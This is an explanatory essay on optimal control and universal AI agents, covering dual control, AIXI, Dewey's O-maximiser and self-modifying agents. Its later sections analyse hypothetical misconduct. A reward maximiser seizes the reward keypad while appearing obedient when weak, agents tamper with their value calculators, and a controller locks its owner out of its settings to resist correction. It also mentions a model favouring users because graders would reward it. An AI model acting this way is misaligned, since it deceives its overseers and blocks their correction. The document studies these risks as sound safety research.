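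If there is only one step, caution is optimal, because the controller will never use what it learns. With two steps, the first action can reduce the total expected cost by providing information that improves the second. Klenske and Hennig computed the expected cost of the first action in a two-step problem, which they had to do by sampling because the averages have no closed form even with so few steps. The cost was lowest on either side of zero, so the best first action was a deliberate push.

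Bellman's equation covers all this in principle, if the unknown b becomes part of the state along with the temperature, but the combined problem is almost always too hard to solve exactly. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes Feldbaum's closing paper of 1963, in which he called approximate methods the most important problem for the immediate future. Exact solutions are still rare. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, found one for a controller with a single input, whose opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. The optimal policy adds a random component to its actions to learn more while data are scarce, and treats its estimates as correct once it has enough data.

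### Beliefs as states

A robot in an office building may be fairly sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. The average of those positions is useless, so a Kalman filter won't help. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied control problems with hidden states of this general kind, which AI researchers now call partially observable Markov decision processes. The solution is to use the controller's belief, a probability for every possible state, as the state in Bellman's equation.

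Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the updating of a belief with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. After one move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second it is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot is probably at the east end, beyond the goal. The general rule for an action a and an observation o is

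b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s and the results are scaled to add up to 1.

An agent needs no special rule for gathering information, just as it needs none for consulting the forecast. Reading a sign on the wall changes its belief, walking down the corridor changes both its belief and its position, and the agent uses Bellman's equation to compare the two actions by the total reward each leads to. In the heating example, where the controller's belief is the number p, a sharper belief is worth having because the best expected score is 9 at p = 0 and 8 at p = 1, but only 6 at the threshold of one third.

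Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model, so the expected rewards are accurate. The method therefore needs such a model, and it also needs a small problem. Their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, although approximate methods found a very good solution to a corridor problem with 89 states.

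### The hungry monkey

AI programs of the early 1970s planned by logic. In a standard exercise, a monkey has to push a box under some bananas and climb on it. A planner would find the sequence "walk to the box, push it, climb, eat", but had no way to weigh a nearby box against a sturdier one. Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, assigned numerical values to the goal and the actions. Getting to eat the bananas is worth 200 points. With the best box, the walk subtracts 13 points, the push 36, the climb 20 and the act of eating 5, so a successful plan is worth 126.

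Feldman and Sproull then supposed that the box might be cardboard and collapse. If it is wooden with probability 0.8, the plan's expected utility is 0.8 × 126 − 0.2 × 69 = 87. Having a second box to try after a collapse raises this to 96. The monkey can also thump the box before pushing it, which lowers the score by 10 points and always reveals the material correctly. One time in five, the thump prevents a wasted push and climb that would lose 56 points, so it saves 11.2 points on average, for a net gain of 1.2. Looking from across the room lowers the score by 20 points and could save at most 0.2 × 69 = 13.8 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. The best plan they found, with both tests and recoveries available, scored 105.

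Because planning also takes effort, their program keeps planning only if the most that a perfect plan could gain exceeds the cost of more planning. Otherwise it looks or acts. They called this rule crude because the maximum gain may be far above the likely gain, and wrote that the expected gain would be better if anyone could compute it.

The number of probabilities required was a further obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million possible combinations, and a program that reasons from test results may need a probability for each. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988), in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed new representations that made this manageable. One of these, the belief network, is a diagram with an arrow to each fact from every fact that directly influences it. If none of the twenty has more than three such influences, 160 numbers are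 enough. An influence diagram adds the decisions and the utility. For the house, arrows would run from the weather to the barometer, from the barometer to the heating decision, and from both the weather and the decision to the householder's score. Horvitz and colleagues also argued that AI and the decision sciences had common roots and similar goals.

### The cost of thinking

Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the expected gain that Feldman and Sproull had wanted. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice, minus the loss from the delay. A computation that can't change the choice is therefore worth nothing, even if it reveals a lot. Suppose the heating controller, at p = 0.3, could run a slower weather simulation that has a one in four chance of raising p to 0.6 and otherwise lowers it to 0.2. Only the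 rise to 0.6 would change the decision, and the change would improve the score by 3.2 points. The simulation is therefore worth 0.8 points before subtracting the loss from the delay.

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, whose value would also have to be worked out, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by looking one computation ahead and making quick estimates, which they used to decide which positions a game-playing program should examine.

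Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, raised a more basic objection in the 1950s. He argued that people and other organisms lack both the knowledge and the computing power to maximise anything, and that they instead settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Somebody selling a house, for instance, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises the price if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. Simon had also worked on optimisation himself. In 1956 he proved that a planner with quadratic costs can treat expected future quantities as certain, a result closely related to the shortcut in the separation principle.

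A defender of maximising can reply that the seller's rule may itself be optimal. Suppose offers are spread evenly between £200,000 and £300,000 and waiting for each new one costs £2,000. The best policy is then to accept the first offer of at least £280,000, because at that price the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting. But sellers can only calculate this if they know the range of offers and the cost of waiting, and Simon's point was that real sellers often don't.

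Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a more general reply in 1995, which they called bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of all the programs its hardware can run, in the environments it will face. Because they optimised over programs instead of individual actions, the best program may satisfice, or follow a simple rule such as "heat if the chance of cold exceeds one third". The definition is consistent with Simon's account of how limited agents behave, and it also gives a standard for judging them. However, the designer now has the hard work of understanding the environment and searching through the programs. Russell and Subramanian could prove programs optimal only in restricted settings. For wider use they proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well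 as any rival on the original machine.

### The textbook's agents

In the same year, Russell and Norvig's textbook arranged agent designs by what each adds to the one before. The table uses the names from later editions. The 1995 edition described the second kind as an agent "that keeps track of the world" and covered the learning agent in a later chapter.

| Agent | What it adds | A heating controller of this kind |
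|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Rules that link the current percept to an action | Runs the furnace when the thermometer reads below 19°C |
| Model-based reflex | A memory of the situation, with knowledge of how the world changes and what actions do | Allows for a window that it saw open an hour ago |
| Goal-based | Predictions of what an action will lead to, and a goal to check them against | Starts at five so that the room is warm by seven |
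| Utility-based | A score for each predicted state | Weighs the chance of a cold night against the fuel |
| Learning | A part that improves the other parts | Corrects its model when the morning reading is a surprise |

The labels in the utility-based diagram are written in the first person, as the agent. The world model's prediction is labeled "What it will be like if I do action A", and the utility function is labeled "How happy I will be in such a state". The utility box is the only one that the goal-based diagram lacks.

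A goal only divides states into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Russell and Norvig gave two situations in which goals are not enough: when goals such as speed and safety conflict, and when the agent can't be certain of achieving any of several goals and has to weigh each goal's importance against its chance of success. The diagram has no box for probabilities, which the later chapters on decisions cover along with Bellman's method.

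The learning agent has a critic that judges results by a fixed outside standard, a learning element that makes the changes, and a problem generator that suggests exploratory actions. The problem generator does the job of Feldbaum's trial actions. But as a separate component it leaves open how much exploration is worth its cost, which dual control tries to settle within a single optimisation. (Russell later proposed agents that are uncertain about the standard itself.)

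### Who cited control theory

Feldman and Sproull cite work in AI, decision analysis and operations research (the mathematical study of how organisations should allocate resources), but none in control theory. They mention dynamic programming once, without a citation. Two of their sources appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Systems Science and Cybernetics*, but one is about search algorithms and the other about the economic value of analysis.

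The work on hidden states had closer links to control. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, credited the framework to operations research. Their longer 1998 paper also cites Kalman's filter, Åström's work and a textbook on optimal control by Dimitri Bertsekas. It doesn't cite Feldbaum, even though one of its main themes is choosing actions partly for the information they provide. Klenske and Hennig, who do cite him, wrote in 2015 that researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning knew of the approximate dual controllers of the 1970s but that the work had not received widespread attention.

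In 1995, Russell and Norvig credited Bellman with the method of solving sequential decisions, but their opening history of the fields behind AI had no section on control theory. In their notes on the idea of an agent, they pointed to economics and behaviourist psychology. They added a section on control theory and cybernetics in the second edition in 2003.

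## AIXI, a universal agent driven by reward

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its environment. It is far more uncertain than the controller with the new heat pump, which lacked a single number. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's predictions. AIXI is a mathematical definition of how an agent with unlimited computing power would act, so no computer can run it exactly. The value-learning proposals of 2011 started from this definition.

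### Building the formula

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) begins with what he calls the "cybernetic agent model", the usual exchange of actions aₜ and percepts eₜ, with a reward rₜ in each percept. The environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. It runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The program must print each percept before it reads the next action, so later actions can't affect earlier percepts.

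If the agent knew q, it could plan with Bellman's equation. AIXI doesn't know q, so it considers every program that would have printed exactly the percepts received so far, given the actions taken. It weights these programs by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Short programs therefore count for more, as Occam's razor recommends, but every program that fits the record keeps some weight. The weight of a whole sequence of percepts, given the actions, is

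ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over the programs q that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ. This is Solomonoff's prior, extended to include actions.

These programs are deterministic, but the prior can also be written as a sum over probabilistic environments, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest description. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms agree up to a constant factor for sequence prediction.

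Suppose the agent's last step is m. Working back from there, as in Bellman's method, it averages over the percepts that might follow each action and takes the best action. Each later action can depend on the percepts that came before it, so sums over percepts alternate with maxima over actions:

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Here "argmax" picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same total wouldn't change which action is best.

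This is Bellman's equation with the whole interaction history as the state. Bellman's method saves work when different plans lead to the same state, but a history never occurs twice. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁸ branches.

### A choice between two programs

Suppose the householder marks the controller from 0 to 9 every morning. The house has a boiler and a heat pump, and so far the controller has used only the boiler, which always earned a 6. Suppose also that just two programs fit this record. Both predict another 6 for the boiler. The shorter program, of 3 bits, predicts a 4 for the heat pump, and the longer one, of 5 bits, predicts a 9. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after dividing by the total. (Realistic programs would be far longer, but lengths of 1,003 and 1,005 bits would give the same shares.)

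If only tonight counts, the boiler is worth 6 and the heat pump 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, so the agent uses the boiler. With three nights left, it has more to consider:

- Using the boiler every night earns 18.
- Trying the heat pump tonight earns 5 on average, and the mark in the morning eliminates one of the programs. After a 4 the agent goes back to the boiler, and after a 9 it keeps the heat pump. Each of the other two nights is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6, for a total of 18.2.

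The agent tries the heat pump. With two nights left, it would use the boiler instead, because the totals are 12 for the boiler and 11.6 for trying the heat pump. As in dual control, whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter considered this horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in his model.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI's strongest guarantee is about prediction. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of Hutter's proof, which limits the sum of the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities at every step. If the environment is computable and its shortest description has K bits, the sum is at most K × ln 2. For a 1,000-bit environment, that is about 693 over an unlimited lifetime, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The guarantee covers only the actions the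 agent takes, so a controller that always uses the boiler will predict the boiler's marks perfectly but never find out about the heat pump.

By definition, AIXI earns the highest expected reward according to its own prior. Hutter also expected it to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He presented this as a claim that needed support, and one of his own examples shows that no agent can do well in every environment. In one environment, the first action decides between a reward of 1 forever and a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment, the same two actions have the opposite results. The agent has no evidence before its first action, and whichever action it chooses would earn it 0 forever in one of the two environments.

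Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy has this property, even one that never does anything. To do better than a given policy in some environment, another policy must at some point act differently. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like the original policy at that point, and 0 forever to any other agent, so the other policy does worse there.

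The agent's choices also depend on the reference machine. A program's length depends on the machine's programming language, and in another language the two programs for the house might be 5 and 3 bits long instead of 3 and 5. The heat pump would then be worth 8 tonight, and the agent would use it at once. For a pure predictor, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, because new data keep correcting the bias. But an agent's actions determine which data it gets, so it may never get the data that would correct its bias.

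Leike and Hutter demonstrated this with a prior they call dogmatic. They take any computable policy, such as "always use the boiler", and give nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then gives a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as a normal one, so no experience can reduce its weight. AIXI will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the task is to predict bits, for example, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

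Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and a defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose one. But Leike and Hutter know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. Forcing the agent to explore more does help. BayesExp, an agent with such a rule, approaches the best achievable reward in a long-run average sense, whatever the machine, but it sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The 2015 results show that AIXI does not in general learn an accurate model quickly and then act optimally, contrary to what Veness and colleagues had written. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a machine.

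### Approximating AIXI

To apply the formula exactly, an agent would have to know which programs print the percepts it has received, but no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print anything more. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can find AIXI's actions, even if it may keep revising its guess before settling on the right one. Such a program does exist for a version of AIXI that only has to come within a chosen margin of the highest expected reward, though nobody could tell when its guesses had settled.

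Hutter proposed a computable version called AIXItl, which considers every program of up to l bits that decides within t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring. AIXItl uses only programs proven never to overestimate the reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A decision takes about t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10³⁰ when l is only 100.

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. It predicts with a mixture of simple models instead of the set of all programs. These models look only at the most recent part of the history, and the simpler ones get more weight. The agent had to learn the rules of each task from experience, and it came close to the best possible score on eight small tasks, given the following resources.

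| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps of experience | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Find the third of four squares that look identical | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese in a maze where some places look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then open the other | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 12.6 |
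| Grid | Reach one corner of a 4 × 4 grid without useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats a winning rock | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Play a three-card poker game against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

Planning several steps ahead mattered most in Extended Tiger. The agent averaged 3.97 points per step there, but a simpler planner that compared only first actions and then simulated random play averaged −0.97.

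The ninth task was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could not cope with real images or sound. It also had to take random actions to explore, because calculating the value of exploration from the formula took too long. The experiments showed that the formula could guide a working design, but on problems far smaller than those AI systems now handle.

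### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. Every program in AIXI's mixture takes the actions as input from outside. None can represent that the environment also contains the machinery that chooses those actions.

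Suppose a computer in the cellar ran a good approximation of AIXI, and one of its actions would flood the cellar. The agent could predict the water, and perhaps a low mark in the morning. But it would still plan its actions for the following nights as if nothing in the cellar could stop it from choosing them. Its record wouldn't correct this mistake, because every percept in it dates from a time when the computer was working. If flooding the cellar had some small benefit, the agent could destroy its own hardware without foreseeing that it would no longer be able to act.

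Hutter discussed a similar case in 2003. If a robot's parts wear out gradually, its rewards fall and it can learn to look after itself. But a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop before it has time to learn anything. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, like the reflexes of animals.

The formula has something that resembles death. A program in the mixture can stop printing percepts, and AIXI in effect counts the missing rewards as zero. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent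 plays safe. But they know of no strong argument that programs in the mixture tend to stop printing when the agent is in real danger. Treating death as zero also perversely makes dying the best available outcome if all rewards are negative.

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as parts of one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that in an environment where each percept copies the last action, there are some sequences of actions for which the agent never becomes reliably certain of this rule. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for every environment without randomness. The failure also requires an opponent to pick the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.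 It is still unknown whether the agent behaves well when it picks its own actions.

A related difficulty is that a world containing a second AIXI may be missing from the first one's hypotheses, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour can't be approximated this way.

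In 2015 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way around this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if the program can consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. An agent with such an oracle, reflective AIXI, can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of output symbols, a program can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. It is unclear, for instance, how it would deal with improving itself.

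### Where the reward comes from

Researchers still use AIXI as a reference point and develop new variants of it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call universal AI theoretically well understood and put it at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), one such variant, doesn't model its environment. It uses the total reward over a fixed number of steps, rounded to a fixed set of levels.

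All these designs take their reward from outside. Hutter explained that humans would eventually be the environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But the formula only adds up the numbers, so a 9 that the householder types out of politeness, or that a visiting child enters, counts exactly as much as a 9 for a comfortable night. Hutter also warned that an intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. The formula defines how to predict and choose, but not what goals the agent should have.

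## Replacing the reward with a utility function

A controller that follows Hutter's formula looks after the house only while that is the best way to collect high marks. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed an agent that needs no marks. Its designers give it a utility function U over whole interaction histories, and the agent applies U to the histories it predicts. Dewey called it an observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser. It chooses the action

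aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ U(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) × P(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ | a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁aₜ),

where the sum runs over every way the history could continue, from action aₜ to the last step m. In the same notation, AIXI has the sum of future rewards, rₜ + … + rₘ, in place of U.

Dewey took this setup from Nick Hay, whose student dissertation *Optimal Agents* (2005) defined the best agent as the one with the highest expected utility over complete histories. The sum of rewards is one such utility function.

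Suppose the householder wants to add up the nightly scores and subtract 6 points whenever the unheated house gets cold two nights in a row. Last night was cold and the heating was off. Tonight is the last night that counts, and the chance of cold is 0.3. The value of heating is still 5.9, but the penalty lowers the value of not heating from 6.3 to 6.3 − 0.3 × 6 = 4.5, so the controller turns the heating on. A controller trained on the householder's marks could learn to do the same, but only after the householder had marked enough pairs of cold nights to reveal the pattern.

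Dewey did not specify P, and one reader of his draft complained that unfinished parts like this can hide the problems of a whole approach. P has to predict the agent's own later actions as well as its percepts, whereas AIXI's formula assumes that each later action will be the best available, a difference that matters for an agent that can rewrite itself.

### Utilities without an average

AIXI adds up a limited number of rewards, each within a fixed range, so its expected total reward always exists. A utility function over histories might have no upper or lower limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Peter de Blanc considered agents whose hypotheses include every computable environment. He proved that, under some further assumptions, if such an agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

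A short program can specify an enormous number, so utilities can grow faster than the weights of the programs shrink. Suppose that the nth hypothesis has weight 2^(−n), and that under it an action leads to a utility of 4ⁿ if n is even and −4ⁿ if n is odd. The weighted utilities are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, and their running total is −2, 2, −6, 10 and so on. The swings keep growing and the total never settles, so the agent has no value for this action to compare with the value of another. A bounded U avoids this problem, and the householder's table is bounded.

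A different problem arises when a program stops printing percepts, because the agent then has only a partial history and U is defined only for complete histories. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter compare two remedies. Designers can treat the break as the agent's death and give the partial history its own score, or they can treat it as ignorance about what comes next and have the agent assume the worst possible continuation.

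Suppose the agent plans for ten nights. Programs with 0.9 of the weight predict a complete history worth 60, and a program with the other 0.1 stops after three nights that earned 18. If the householder considers losing the controller a disaster and scores it at −50, the plan is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 = 49. If the agent instead assumes the worst about the other seven nights, scoring each at 0, the plan is worth 54 + 1.8 = 55.8. Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual way of valuing rewards as a special case of assuming the worst. But that rule can't reproduce the −50 score for death, because −50 is lower than the score of any complete history that begins with those three nights.

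### Taking over the rewarder

Dewey removed the reward because he expected a sufficiently capable reward maximiser to take control of whatever hands out the rewards, regardless of the task its designers had in mind. Hutter had already given a similar warning.

Suppose each evening's forecast puts the chance of cold at either 0.8 or 0.2, with both equally likely. As calculated earlier, the best decisions then average 7.3 points a night by the householder's table, or 73 over ten nights. If the householder's marks follow the table, a reward maximiser can expect to earn 73 points by heating the house well. If it gets control of the keypad, it can enter ten 9s and earn 90, whatever happens to the house. Suppose also that the householder disconnects it after a failed attempt, so that it earns nothing. Trying for the keypad then gives a higher expected reward if the chance of success is above 73/90,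 or about 0.81. A controller with a smaller chance leaves the keypad alone and looks obedient. Good behaviour in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a capable one will behave well, and Dewey was writing about agents far more capable than people.

Now give the O-maximiser an opportunity to rewrite its table so that every outcome scores 9. With that table it would have no reason ever to heat the house. Suppose it would leave the heating off. By the present table, ten such nights are worth 45 points, against 73 if it leaves the table alone, so it declines. The new table would award those nights 90, but that number never enters the comparison, because the agent judges both futures with the function it has now. Dewey allowed one exception, a U that directly values histories in which the agent alters itself. (An O-maximiser might still deceive its own sensors, since U scores what it observes.)

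### Hardware that computes a value

In Tyler's Usenet thread about the draft, Curt Welch accepted the argument about reward maximisers but denied that O-maximisers were any different. A real O-maximiser needs hardware that calculates expected value. Welch argued that such a machine is two machines, one that calculates value and one that picks actions to maximise the calculator's output. The calculator then serves as the source of reward, and a clever enough agent will discover that it can tamper with the calculator. Welch thought it made no difference whether people called that hardware part of the agent or part of the environment.

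Dewey replied that an O-maximiser uses its utility calculation to choose between options and doesn't try to make the calculation come out high in the future. The dispute is over what "maximise the calculator's output" means. This evening the controller maximises in one sense when it runs the calculator once for each option, gets 73 and 45, and takes the option with the larger result. A different machine with the same calculator would choose whatever makes the calculator print the largest numbers over the next ten nights, and that machine would rewrite the table. Welch's description fits both machines, so the presence of the calculator doesn't show that the agent will tamper with it.

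He was right, though, that Dewey's formula describes a calculation, not a physical device. An O-maximiser that is badly built or has worn-out parts may not do what the formula specifies. A later version of Dewey's paper distinguished the agent from its physical implementation, but because P was unspecified, readers could not check whether the agent would look after that implementation.

Tyler took a middle position. Designers can install a goal directly in an agent that evaluates outcomes itself, whereas an agent with an outside evaluator has to work out the goal from its rewards. But he doubted that this would make much difference to wireheading, and his analysis of similar designs suggested that they would wirehead unless their designers took special care. Welch thought that designers might protect a machine by entangling the value signal with the rest of the machine, so that tampering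 would break it before it could benefit. He expected an arms race between such protections and increasingly intelligent agents.

### A final reward equal to the utility

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a mathematical objection. Take any O-maximiser, he suggested, set every reward before the last step to 0, and make the last reward equal to the utility of the whole history. In the draft that Hibbard read, utility belonged to outcomes o that the agent infers from the history, so the last reward was

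rₘ = Σ U(o) × P(o | a₁e₁…aₘeₘ).

A reward maximiser with these rewards would behave exactly like the O-maximiser. If so, Dewey's argument that reward maximisers seize their rewards would also apply to O-maximisers.

Dewey answered that rewards are part of the percepts and come from the environment, so nobody can make rₘ equal to a formula just by defining it that way. Something in the world has to compute the number and send it. Suppose a sealed box in the house records all ten nights and then sends a reward equal to their total value in the householder's table. If the agent can't open the box, Hibbard's reward maximiser and the O-maximiser have the same best plan, which scores 73. If the agent can open the box and make it send 90, the reward maximiser has a reason to do so. For the O-maximiser, a history with a forged reward and ten unheated nights is still worth 45.

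Hibbard's agent would also receive only zero rewards until the end, so it couldn't learn from experience what the final reward depends on. Someone would have to build U into its beliefs beforehand. Hibbard's equivalence is correct for a reward that the agent already understands and can't influence, but Dewey's argument was about rewards that the agent can influence.

The reverse construction needs no such conditions. If U adds up the rewards in the percepts, the O-maximiser is a reward maximiser and will take the keypad. Dewey's design therefore protects the house only if U scores something other than a signal the agent can seize.

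### Training any behaviour

Tyler's own objection was that both designs are universal learners. His argument assumed that designers could program a reward maximiser's reward function and give it false memories, from before it was switched on, of lessons such as "when you see this, do this and nothing else". With enough of these memories, he argued, the agent would produce any finite sequence of actions its designers wanted in response to any finite set of inputs, provided that the actions didn't destroy it. He called this "universal action" and saw no reason to think that O-maximisers had different dynamics.

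Dewey called the idea "good food for thought" and admitted that his argument needed strengthening. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors later gave Tyler's claim some support, since they can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. The practical obstacle is the number of lessons, since with 16 possible percepts there are 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, different sequences of ten.

Tyler's construction also shows less than he thought. An agent that has learned to heat the house on a given list of evenings may be doing so to keep the house warm or to earn the marks, and it behaves the same way on those evenings in either case. The difference Dewey had in mind appears when the agent gets an option that the lessons didn't cover, such as access to the keypad.

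### Present, future and unexamined utility functions

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter settled part of this dispute in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Each action in their model has one part that affects the world and another that can change the agent itself. They defined three ways for such an agent to value its future.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
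- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that changing itself won't change how it behaves later.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its changed self would behave.

Suppose the maker of the heating controller offers a software update that comes with a fuel voucher, worth 1 point under the current table. The update also sets every score in the table to 9, and the controller will never heat the house after that.

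| Agent | Ten nights with the update | Ten nights without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 90 | 73 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 74 | 73 | Installs it |
| Realistic | 46 | 73 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent acts to get the high scores, while the ignorant agent acts only to get the voucher and expects to keep heating the house as before. Both end up with a cold house, worth 46 points by the original table.

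Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that is always satisfied. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy can never gain by changing itself, so it makes only changes that leave it no worse off according to its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that its utility function and beliefs about the world do not depend on the modifications. These conditions rule out the exception that Dewey had allowed.

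Welch's machine is hedonistic because it acts to raise the future output of its own calculator. Dewey's O-maximiser is realistic if P correctly predicts what the agent would do after rewriting itself. But if designers put U into AIXI's original formula, the agent will assume that all its later actions maximise U and make the ignorant agent's mistake. So Dewey was right that an agent can contain a value calculator and have no incentive to tamper with it, but besides using its present utility function, the agent has to foresee the consequences of changing itself.

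This protection covers only the utility function. A realistic agent whose current utility function adds up rewards will keep that function but still take control of the keypad.

A realistic controller also protects mistakes in its utility function. When fuel becomes more expensive, the householder wants to lower the two heating scores to 6 and 3, which would raise the threshold for heating to a 0.5 chance of cold. On an evening with a 0.4 chance of cold, the controller would then leave the heating off, which loses 0.8 points by its current table. If locking the householder out of the settings loses fewer points than all such evenings together, a realistic controller will do it. Everitt and colleagues listed resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents.

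### Do trained models follow their grader?

The theorems describe agents whose designers write the value function, which developers of large language models don't do. They train models such as OpenAI's o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often a program, scores the model's answers and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward need not appear in anything the model reads. A model might learn to choose answers according to what its grader rewards or what its developers intended, and as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which from the answers alone.

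In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They tried to measure it by changing what models believe about their graders. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because models recognise the test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

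The researchers instead trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. Some described a grader that gives higher scores to Python code with list comprehensions, which build a list in one line, and users who prefer loops, which add items one at a time. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, not what AI models do, so the models had no example to copy.

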